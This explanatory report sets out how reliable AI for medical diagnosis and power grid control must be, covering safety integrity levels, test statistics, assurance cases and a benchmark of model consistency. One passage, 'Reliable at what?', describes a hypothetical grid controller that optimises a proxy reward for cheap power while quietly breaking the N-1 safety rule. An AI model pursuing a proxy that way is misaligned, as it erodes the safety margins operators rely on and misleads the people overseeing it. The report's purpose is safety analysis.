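# Reliability and Alignment Requirements for AI in Medical Diagnosis and Power Grid Control

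## What does AI do in diagnosis and in grid control, and how can it fail?

Medical diagnosis determines what disease, if any, a patient has, and power grid control moves electricity from power plants to customers, second by second, without overloading the equipment in between. Artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that learns its behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is now used in both. In diagnosis, it has gone as far as clearing some patients without a doctor looking at their medical images. In grid control rooms, it mostly supplies forecasts and alerts, while people run the grid.

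Engineers call AI systems for diagnosis and grid control safety-critical because a failure can injure their users, the public or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US expert committee of the National Academies, lists diagnostic imaging and power grid control alongside flight controls and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. The committee treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often a harm happens with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate for that use. A frequent, moderate harm can therefore carry the same risk as a rare catastrophe. Diagnostic errors are mostly frequent and moderate for society, although a single one may kill the patient, while large grid failures are rare and enormously harmful.

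### From the test to the follow-up

Breast screening illustrates the steps of a diagnosis. A woman with no symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in medical images, reads it and reports any sign of cancer. If the report raises a suspicion, the clinic calls the woman back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue to examine under a microscope. Otherwise, her next screening is a year or more later. Only follow-up shows whether the reading was right. It reveals a false alarm within a few weeks, but a missed cancer may go undetected until the woman finds a lump or has her next mammogram.

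AI enters mainly at the reading. How much harm an error can do there depends on what the software's output replaces.

AI's most modest role in diagnosis is to sort scans. Triage software checks each scan as it arrives and moves possible emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the radiologist's list. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a tool that looks for 14 conditions in one CT scan and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that authorizes medical devices for sale. A radiologist still reads every scan, so an emergency that the software misses waits its ordinary turn. That wait is usually tolerable, but it may not be for a patient with a stroke.

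Software can also act as a second reader, marking suspicious areas on an image that a specialist also examines. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, gives the example of Paige Prostate Detect, the first AI software with FDA authorization to help pathologists read digitized slides of prostate biopsies. With a second reader, a cancer is missed only if both the software and the pathologist overlook it, if the pathologist dismisses a correct mark, or if the software's output leads the pathologist to abandon a correct finding.

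An AI system that is the sole reader has no such backup. LumineticsCore, which IntuitionLabs describes as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading them. In September 2026 the company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports normal breast screening exams in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist, according to Blake. A human still reads any mammogram that the software flags as suspicious, so the main danger is that the software will report a cancer as normal.

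The newest role is the conversational adviser, which answers a clinician's or patient's description of a problem in ordinary language. Clinicians and patients can use it at any step of diagnosis, even before any test. It has no fixed list of diseases to look for, and its input is whatever the person chooses to type.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test or a reader separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of sick people flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy people cleared. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10 of them have the disease. The test flags 9 of the sick people and about 50 of the 990 healthy people, so most of the people it flags are healthy. Most diagnostic software produces a score, and its makers choose the score above which it raises a flag. Lowering that threshold catches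 more disease but also flags more healthy people. A triage tool can still be useful with many false flags, since each one only changes the order of a list. Software that clears patients by itself needs very high sensitivity, because nobody rechecks the people it clears.

### Keeping a grid in balance

A grid operator has to do almost everything immediately. *Overview of the North American Electric Power System* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traces the difficulty of the job to two physical facts. First, electricity travels at close to the speed of light and is expensive to store in bulk, so power plants have to produce it the instant it is used. Large batteries have eased this constraint a little since 2004. Second, nobody can steer electricity, because it spreads over every available path from plants to customers in inverse proportion to each path's impedance, the alternating-current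 version of resistance.

The frequency of a power grid's alternating current shows whether supply matches demand. Generators across an interconnected grid turn in step, and in North America they keep the current alternating at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the plants produce and rises when the plants produce too much. Small deviations are normal, but large ones can damage turbine blades. If the frequency drops far enough, automatic equipment begins load shedding, which means disconnecting blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. To prevent large deviations, operators dispatch the plants, telling each one how much to produce, typically hour by hour. Automatic controls then adjust the output continuously within the hour.

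Even when supply matches demand across the whole grid, an individual line can carry too much current. The current heats the line, which makes it stretch and sag. If it sags close enough to a tree, current jumps to the tree and the line shorts out. Operators can't directly set how much current each line carries, so the main way to relieve an overloaded line is to have some plants produce less and others more.

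The N-1 rule, which governs most of an operator's decisions, requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 120 MW into a city. Each carries 60 MW, well within its rating. But if lightning takes out one line, all 120 MW shifts at once to the other, putting it 20% over its rating. The grid therefore violates the rule even while both lines are working. To comply, operators have to limit the total to 100 MW by turning plants on the far side down by 20 MW and plants near the city up by 20 MW. That normally costs money, since the cheaper plants were already running.

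In practice, lines often have a higher emergency rating for short periods. If each of these lines could carry 120 MW for a while, operators could leave them at 60 MW each, as long as they could reduce the flow quickly after a loss. The rule also applies again after each loss. Under the policy that the Task Force described, operators then had at most 30 minutes to get back within normal limits and prepare for the next failure. In the example, they would have that long to prepare for the city to lose its last line.

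Checking all this by eye is impossible on a grid with thousands of lines, so the control room relies on a state estimator, software that takes measurements from across the grid, some of them late, missing or wrong, and computes the grid condition that fits them best. Other software then uses that estimate to simulate the loss of each important component in turn and calculate where the power would flow. The results show operators which single failures the grid could not currently survive. If the estimate is wrong, the results may show that the grid would survive a failure when it would not.

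Some events, such as stability problems that can develop within a few cycles (each a sixtieth of a second), are too fast for any of this. Protective relays handle these events. They measure the current and voltage at one place and disconnect a line or generator when the readings cross a preset limit, without waiting for human approval. Grids therefore already use automation that can act on its own. But an engineer chose each relay's settings, can state them in full and can test the relay against them. This is much harder to do for a system that learned its behavior from data.

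### Three kinds of AI

The systems in question come in three main kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

Most of these systems are fixed predictive models. Developers collect many examples with the right answer attached, such as mammograms with a record of whether cancer followed, adjust a mathematical model until its outputs match the answers, and then freeze it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organization that runs most of the Texas grid, gives equivalent examples from the power industry, such as forecasting demand from temperature and the time of day, or estimating from sensor readings whether a transformer needs maintenance. A frozen model is easier to test because it doesn't change. Its typical weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it meets in use. For example, the patterns it learned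 can stop holding when a hospital buys a new scanner or many data centers open in a region.

Language models train on large amounts of text, at first by predicting the next word, and they answer in free text. Developers can also give them tools, such as a program that calculates power flows. ERCOT saw promise in them as assistants but listed several obstacles to critical use, including scarce training data about power systems, probabilistic outputs, and no built-in guarantee that outputs obey the laws of physics. Models have improved a great deal since ERCOT published that review in August 2025, and one that calls a power-flow program no longer has to estimate the flows itself. The same question can still get different answers, however. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, adds the medical concern that such systems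 may generate false content, and a fluent wrong answer is harder to spot than a low score on a scan.

The remaining kind is the controller trained by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and learns a policy, which maps each situation to an action. On a grid, the actions might be changes to power plants' output, and the reward might combine low cost with a steady frequency. Because the software makes many errors during training, developers train it in a simulator. The controller can fail if the simulator differs from the real grid or if the reward leaves out something the operators care about.

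### Reliable at what?

That last possibility is a failure of alignment, which is the fit between what an AI system in effect pursues and what the people it serves want from it. Alignment is separate from reliability. Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest need for care and buys a model that predicts health spending, because spending is easy to measure. Spending is then a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The model may predict spending very accurately for years and still rank people who cannot get to a doctor as needing little care. A grid controller rewarded for cheap power but not penalized for breaking the N-1 rule would have the same fault. It would always choose the 60 MW on each line, and on most days it would seem to be the better operator.

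Validation is the check most likely to catch this, because it tests whether a system does what its users need under the conditions of real use. People often confuse it with verification, which tests whether the system meets its written specification and which the spending model would pass.

Assurance is the wider work of justifying confidence that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. In many industries, developers do this with an assurance case, also known as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The National Academies committee notes that such arguments hold only while the system runs in surroundings like those its designers considered. A careful assurance case therefore states an operating envelope, the range of inputs and conditions within which people may use the system. For example, "reads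 mammograms" is too vague for a clinic to check its own use against, so a better envelope names the machines, the age of the women and the image quality.

### Who acts on the output

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, distinguishes three modes in which operators might use AI. In decision support, the AI informs or recommends and a person decides. In co-pilot mode, the AI works through part of the task alongside the person. In active control, the AI itself takes actions, with or without a person's final approval. NERC meant these modes for control rooms, but they apply to medicine with little change.

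| Mode | In diagnosis | In grid control |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Software marks a suspicious spot on a slide that a pathologist is reading | A model forecasts tomorrow's demand for the operators who schedule the plants |
| Co-pilot | Software drafts a report on a chest X-ray for the radiologist to correct | Software drafts a plan for taking a line out of service, and an operator revises it |
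| Active control | Software files a normal screening report that no radiologist reviews | A controller changes the output of plants or batteries |

First Read, a tool from the company Aidoc, uses AI to draft X-ray reports. The FDA has granted it Breakthrough Device designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), which brings faster attention from the agency's reviewers but does not permit the company to sell it.

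The modes describe who acts, which is only loosely related to how much is at stake. Triage software acts on its own when it reorders a list of scans, but a radiologist soon sees every scan on the list. A demand forecast only informs decisions that operators make. If it is far too low on the hottest day of the year, they may still have too few plants available.

### How far use has gone by late 2026

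The FDA's public list of authorized AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, which covered decisions up to June 29. Using the list's decision dates, IntuitionLabs counted 42 authorizations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) lists 1,230 devices in radiology, 154 in cardiology and 76 in neurology. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale.

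The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, warns that the list is not comprehensive, since staff find entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The total also leaves out some software that advises clinicians, which the FDA never reviews because it falls outside the legal definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Authorization does not mean that hospitals use a product or that patients do better because of it. Lunde (2026) summarizes the lack of outcome testing in the title *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

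Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, or that runs on a language model. In March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to a generative application for patients from RecovryAI, and it has since asked for comments on how to regulate such devices (FDA, 2026). For now, though, the authorized systems are overwhelmingly predictive models with narrow tasks. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are using a tool that the FDA has not authorized for diagnosis.

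Nobody publishes a comparable list for grids, so the evidence comes from what operators report about themselves. In its 2025 review, ERCOT, which serves more than 27 million customers, described two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other detects unusual movements in market prices. At PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, a tool called HyperQ is used outside the control room, where it helps staff review applications to connect new power plants. It checks, for example, whether a developer has proved control of the site.

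After a company summit on AI in October 2026, the strategy chief of PJM, a regional transmission organization (RTO), wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," and added that the operator's discretion matters more than ever (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). The possible uses Khan lists include planning outages, judging the health of transformers and helping to train operators. One company's statement does not bind the industry, and ERCOT's review names better real-time control among the hoped-for benefits of automation, but neither company reports handing the running of the grid to a learned controller. Medicine, where AI sometimes serves as the sole reader, has gone further into active control, at least in a few narrow tasks.

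### How harm spreads

The blackout of August 14, 2003, which had nothing to do with AI, helps explain the difference in caution. The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) dates the first deterioration in Ohio to a little after noon. Computer failures at the utility FirstEnergy began at 2:14 pm, and three of its major lines failed between 3:05 and 3:57. Shortly after 4 pm, the failures began to cascade. Each line that disconnected shifted its power onto others, which then overloaded and disconnected, as in the two-line example but across many more lines. Within seven minutes, the blackout had spread from the Akron area across much of the northeastern United States and Canada, and more than 260 power plants had shut down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. About 50 million people lived in the affected area. Power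 took four days to return in some parts of the United States, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The 2003 blackout took about four hours to build and seven minutes to spread, so people had time to act before it spread but could have done little afterward. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations, rather than to the alarm software that failed or the trees that touched the lines. The same reasoning would apply if an AI system gave a control room bad advice, because somebody would have decided how far to rely on it.

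Most grid errors do little harm. Operators keep plants in reserve, so a poor forecast only costs some money, and the N-1 rule is meant to keep one failure from causing others. The dangerous errors use up the safety margin without any visible effect, like the 60 MW on each line, and can go unnoticed for weeks until lightning strikes a line.

A diagnostic error usually harms only one patient and that person's family, and it does not spread to other patients. The harm is also slow, which leaves time for a second opinion or a repeat test if someone has a reason to ask for one. In both fields, some harm can be undone and some cannot. A false alarm may lead to a biopsy and a few weeks of distress, but if a cancer spreads because it was missed, that spread cannot be reversed. After a blackout, power returns in hours or days and damaged equipment can be replaced over a longer period, but deaths caused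 by the outage are irreversible.

Software can spread a diagnostic error well beyond one patient, because it makes the same mistake in every clinic that runs it, whereas a tired radiologist's mistakes are limited to one clinic. Suppose 100 clinics each screen 5,000 women a year with the same software, 6 in 1,000 of the women have cancer, and an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The software would then miss 150 more cancers a year across all the clinics. Each clinic, with about 30 cancers among its patients, would have only one or two extra misses, spread over the year and mostly discovered later, so no clinic would notice the change in its own records.

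## How reliable must these systems be, and can testing show it?

Software that misses 150 more cancers a year across 100 clinics than it used to has become worse, but was it good enough before, and how could anyone have known? Answering either question requires a reliability target, and the usual way of setting one differs between diagnosis and grid control.

### What counts as reliable enough

In diagnosis, the usual target is current practice. If the radiologists at a clinic find 90 of every 100 cancers, software that replaces one of them should find at least 90. Researchers can test this because human readers make enough errors to count. But two readers with the same average can make different errors. Suppose the radiologists' 10 misses are all small, faint cancers, while the software misses 8 of those and 2 large tumors that any radiologist would have seen. Sensitivity is 90% either way,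 yet the two patients with large tumors are much worse off with the software. A hospital may therefore also require that the software make no new kind of serious error. Specialists have to check this by looking at the misses one by one, because average sensitivity doesn't show which kinds of errors occurred. Even then, a rare enough kind of error may not turn up in the test at all.

People may also want a machine to be much safer than the person it replaces. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), the critical-software specialists Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Diess thought even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. By that standard, ten times safer is not safe enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby find a factor of 100 or even 1,000 plausible. How much safer a machine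 must be is a social and political choice, as they argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), and it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. If an AI reads a scan without a radiologist, the patient bears the risk, while much of the saving may go to the hospital.

Engineers who build protective equipment for factories and power plants more often work to a fixed failure rate. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, which is safety that depends on equipment working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists the failure rates for each level.

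| Level | Equipment needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Equipment in frequent or constant use: chance of a dangerous failure in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
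| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The middle column applies to systems such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, and the right-hand column applies to controllers that run all day. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and the computers that fly an airliner as an example of SIL 4. A radiologist who misses one cancer in ten would barely qualify for SIL 1, the lowest level, which is one reason nobody holds diagnosis to this scale.

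These rates apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out valve, according to the software company itemis. Conventional software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause the same failure whenever the triggering input occurs, so for software the standard prescribes a development process for each level. A trained model also has built-in errors, but nobody can list the inputs that trigger them. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, concludes that it is more practical to treat these errors as random. That makes statistics the natural tool for measuring them.

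Grid planners in North America commonly aim to have enough power plants that a shortage occurs on no more than one day in ten years. This norm covers only the supply of power, not fallen local lines, cascades like the one in 2003, or control software. It allows one shortage per 87,600 hours, a slightly higher rate than the loosest limit in the table. Society can tolerate that rate because operators usually see a shortage coming and can disconnect customers in turn, for an hour or two each. A controller that could start an uncontrolled cascade needs a far stricter target.

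### What a clean test record proves

Suppose software reads scans from *n* people with a disease and misses none of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, and we need to know how high it could be.

If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%, so the largest *p* they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

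To show that the software's miss rate is below 0.1%, testers must have it read about 3,000 diseased cases without a miss. If 0.5% of the people who come for screening have the disease, that means screening about 600,000 people. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 diseased cases, or nearly 950,000 people. Developers can shorten the work by using known cases from hospital archives, but archives mostly hold cancers that somebody found, so they have too few of the ones that are hardest to see.

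A target closer to what human readers achieve is much easier to check. If software finds 180 of 200 cancers, its true sensitivity is probably between about 85% and 94%. At the same prevalence, a study needs 40,000 people to include 200 cancers, which is feasible for a large clinical trial.

At the strictest level, a grid controller must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Showing this by testing takes 300 million hours without such a failure, or about 34,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to 34 years, but North America has only four large interconnected grids to run them on. A simulator can supply more hours, but they count only to the extent that it behaves like the real grid.

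All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten scans of one patient are not ten independent trials, and testing a controller during a month of calm spring weather provides little evidence of how it would behave in an ice storm. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers need a reliable way to tell whether each output was right. This is the harder condition to meet in diagnosis, where it may take a year or more to learn whether a cleared patient had the disease. Grid engineers can calculate within seconds whether an action would overload a line, but they have difficulty choosing test conditions because the dangerous ones are rare and some have never happened.

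### Why most alarms can be false

Sensitivity and specificity can mislead even when they are measured accurately, because what a result means depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 100,000 people take the test from the earlier example, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but only 0.5% of them (500 people) are sick, rather than 1%.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
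| Cleared | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 5,425 people flagged are sick, or about 8%. If the same software is used in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 82% of the people it flags are sick. Doctors in one setting therefore can't use a trial from the other to judge how likely a flagged patient is to be sick.

Only about 1 in 1,900 of the people the software clears is sick, but that is partly because only 1 in 200 were sick to begin with. The software still misses one sick person in ten. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The software is right for 95% of people, while a program that cleared everyone without looking at any scans would be right for 99.5%.

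The same arithmetic applies to grid alarms. Suppose software checks every five minutes whether the grid could survive its next failure, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks made when the grid is safe. Operators would get about 14 false alarms a day. If real danger arises a few times a year, they will have learned to dismiss the alarm long before it is right. To limit false alarms to one a week, the software could raise them in only about 1 in 2,000 of these checks.

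### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

Two papers from 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets targets such as one failure in a billion hours. They are *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

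If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. More generally, under a standard way of representing ignorance, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *n*/(*n* + *t*). A 50% chance of a billion safe hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that this would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

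Butler and Finelli also ruled out the obvious ways around this. Developers can't extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they fix each fault, because nobody can confirm that the trend continues into the extreme range without testing there. Having separate teams write two versions of the program doesn't remove the need for testing either, because an input that is hard for one version is often hard for the other. If each version failed on 1 demand in 10,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail together on only 1 in 100 million, but by the rule of three it would take 300 million demands to show that joint failures are that rare.

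Each test shows less about a trained model than about a conventional program. Engineers can often reason that a conventional program treats similar inputs similarly, so one test covers many cases. Adelard warns that a trained model's output can change unexpectedly between neighboring inputs, which means that a successful test shows little about other inputs. Retraining a model to fix one error can also change its behavior on any other input, so strictly speaking, the test count *n* goes back to zero.

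Whether testing can show that a system is reliable enough depends on how reliable it must be. If diagnostic software has to match a radiologist who finds 90% of cancers, testing it on a few hundred well-chosen cancers can provide much of the evidence that it does. But for a grid controller that could black out a region, no test of the controller alone will be long enough to show that it is reliable enough.

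### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The 50% figure applies only when engineers know nothing else about a system, but they usually know a good deal. They may have examined its design, proved parts of it correct and used the same components for years. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to take that knowledge into account.

Suppose engineers are 95% confident, from examining a system, that it contains no dangerous fault. They then test it for *n* hours and it doesn't fail. The method is conservative because, for the remaining 5%, it assumes whatever failure rate would make the forecast worst. A very high rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low one would hardly matter afterward, so the worst case lies in between. If *q* is the chance that a faulty system gets through the *n* hours of testing, the chance that the system will run for another 10*n* hours is

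(0.95 + 0.05*q*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*q*).

This is lowest, at about 96%, when *q* is near 0.8. The formula *n*/(*n* + *t*), which leaves out the earlier confidence, gives 9%.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this tenfold gain with a gradual rollout, which they call bootstrapping. A new system with few copies might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start. A year of failure-free use then supports a longer period with more copies, and so on. Early users bear more risk than later ones. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that rests on tests and accumulated experience alone, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that bootstrapping is sound only with justified confidence beforehand.

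The result in the example depends mostly on that earlier confidence. If the engineers start only 50% confident, the same calculation gives about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand a trained model well enough for this by examining its internals. A diagnostic model that misses 10% of cancers certainly contains faults, so confidence that it has none is zero and the method can't help. The method can still help with a simple, well-understood check placed around the model.

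### Average scores and consistent performance

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an average score can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often a model that gets a question right once gets it right every time. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 general-purpose models every question six times. From the results they calculated a model's chance of being right on a single try, on all of four tries at one question, and on all 16 tries at a set, with four tries per question.

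| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Four tries at each of four related questions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Small differences between models also grew. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

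If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries right 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). It did much better because its errors clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only on some tries. A doctor who asks a chatbot the same question twice may catch an error that appears only sometimes, but if the chatbot gets the question wrong every time, the second answer will seem to confirm the first.

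The errors also bear on the 1993 arguments. When one of the 12 best models failed in a set, it usually failed on just one of the four similar questions, so a correct answer to one was poor evidence that it would answer the others correctly. Different companies' models also often failed on the same question. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. A second model from another company is therefore a weaker backup than the two models' average scores suggest.

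People and models also found different things hard. The human volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. This is why "as good as a person on average" is an incomplete target. The volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final exam, less often than the best models on a single try.

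These percentages don't show how often a model would fail in a clinic or a control room, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already gotten wrong, and the exam doesn't test medicine or power systems. But their method is easy to reuse. For example, a hospital considering a conversational adviser can describe the same symptoms in several wordings, submit each several times, and count how often every answer is safe.

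The think tank New Lines Institute (2026) argued in March that language models' benchmark scores were rising without matching gains in real-world reliability. The exam results suggest that consistency, at least, is now improving fast. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right 49.7% of the time, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, did so 73.7% of the time.

### From a hazard to an assurance case

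Test scores alone can't show that a system is reliable enough, so engineers combine them with other evidence in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this works for systems such as aircraft controls.

The engineers first identify hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. They look for them in the system's surroundings, including the people who use it, because the harm would occur there. For each hazard, they write a requirement stating what must be true for the risk to be tolerable. They gather evidence from tests, analysis and past use, and write an argument for why it is enough to show that the requirement is met. Then they and their reviewers look for doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters. The case is finished only when someone has refuted each doubt or openly accepted it as a remaining risk.

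The following fragments, one for each field, are invented.

| Step | Software that reports normal mammograms with no radiologist | Software that recommends changes to power plants' output |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A woman with cancer gets a normal report, and nobody looks again until her next screening | An operator follows a recommendation that leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of a line |
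| Requirement | The software clears fewer than 2% of women who have cancer | Every recommendation that reaches the operator satisfies the N-1 rule |
| Evidence | On past exams from 200,000 women, it cleared 12 of the 1,000 who had cancer | A conventional program simulates the loss of each component before a recommendation appears, and in trials it rejected every unsafe plan |
| Argument | The 95% upper bound for 12 misses in 1,000 is just under 2%, and the clinics have similar patients and machines | An unsafe plan cannot pass the check, so safety does not depend on the AI being right |
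| Doubt | Few of the women had breast implants | The check relies on the state estimator, which may be wrong |

The clinic can deal with its doubt by limiting which cases the system handles and having a radiologist read every mammogram from a woman with implants. The grid operator could block recommendations whenever measurements disagree. That would catch some wrong estimates but not all, and somebody has to decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable.

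The grid argument is stronger than the medical one because a plan is easier to check than to devise. The laws of power flow are known, and a conventional program can use them to check a plan. No such program exists for a mammogram, where the only quick check is another reader, so the medical argument has to rely on statistics.

It also has a gap that is easy to overlook. The testers measured how the software did on past exams, but the clinic wants to know how it will do on future ones. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the greatest dangers in assurance are complacency and confirmation bias, and they advise reviewers to ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. Here it might, because if the 1,000 cancers were all ones that radiologists had found, the software could miss every cancer that radiologists overlook and still score just as well.

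Aviation's record suggests that the early steps deserve the most attention. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its requirements. The accidents came from requirements that were wrong or missing. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not addressed the risk that a single faulty sensor could force the plane's nose down. A hospital that uses health spending as a proxy for the need for care makes a similar mistake.

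### What safety engineering can offer for machine learning

The National Academies committee compares the best image classifier it cites, which mislabels 3.0% of the pictures in a standard test, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since the first rate is per picture and safety engineers usually state the second per hour, and the committee's evidence ends in 2024. But the rates differ by a factor of 30 million, far more than the choice of units or two years of progress could make up. The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap by themselves. One reason is that training reduces the average error, to which rare events contribute almost nothing.

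The committee proposes designing a system that stays safe when its learned component is wrong. Engineers can add sensors of a different type, detect faults, or have the model estimate its own uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to a fallback. These techniques are familiar, but the uncertainty estimate is the weak point because it depends on assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. The committee concedes that nobody can check those assumptions before the system is in use. A model trained without examples of a particular disease may be wrong about it while reporting high confidence.

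Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar position from the traditional safety engineering strategies of avoiding faults, tolerating them and recovering from failures. They consider avoidance out of reach for learned components, so they rely mainly on tolerance, which means surrounding the AI with simpler parts that engineers can examine thoroughly. Recovery is reasonable where society can accept some failures. It suits a triage tool, whose mistakes a radiologist can correct within hours, much better than a controller that could start a cascade. Other researchers focus more on making the model itself trustworthy through training and built-in limits. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in that, but they would give it little weight in an assurance case.

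International standards have only begun to cover learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is the main attempt to connect AI with functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment run by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI under existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. For Class III, no known methods do. As a technical report, it offers guidance and contains no requirements that a product could meet or fail to meet.

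The National Academies committee notes that many current safety standards don't address machine learning directly and that some forbid certain uses of it. Developers who can't show that they followed accepted good practice will therefore need some other safety argument, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology. Where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large, the Institution advises developers to err on the side of caution.

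In medicine, regulators and hospitals mostly rely on doctors to catch errors in the advice that imaging software gives, and the doctor remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee calls this reliance generally inconsistent with safety-critical practice, in which developers must show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention. The committee wants manufacturers of all such systems to demonstrate safety before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to work out what went wrong after an accident.

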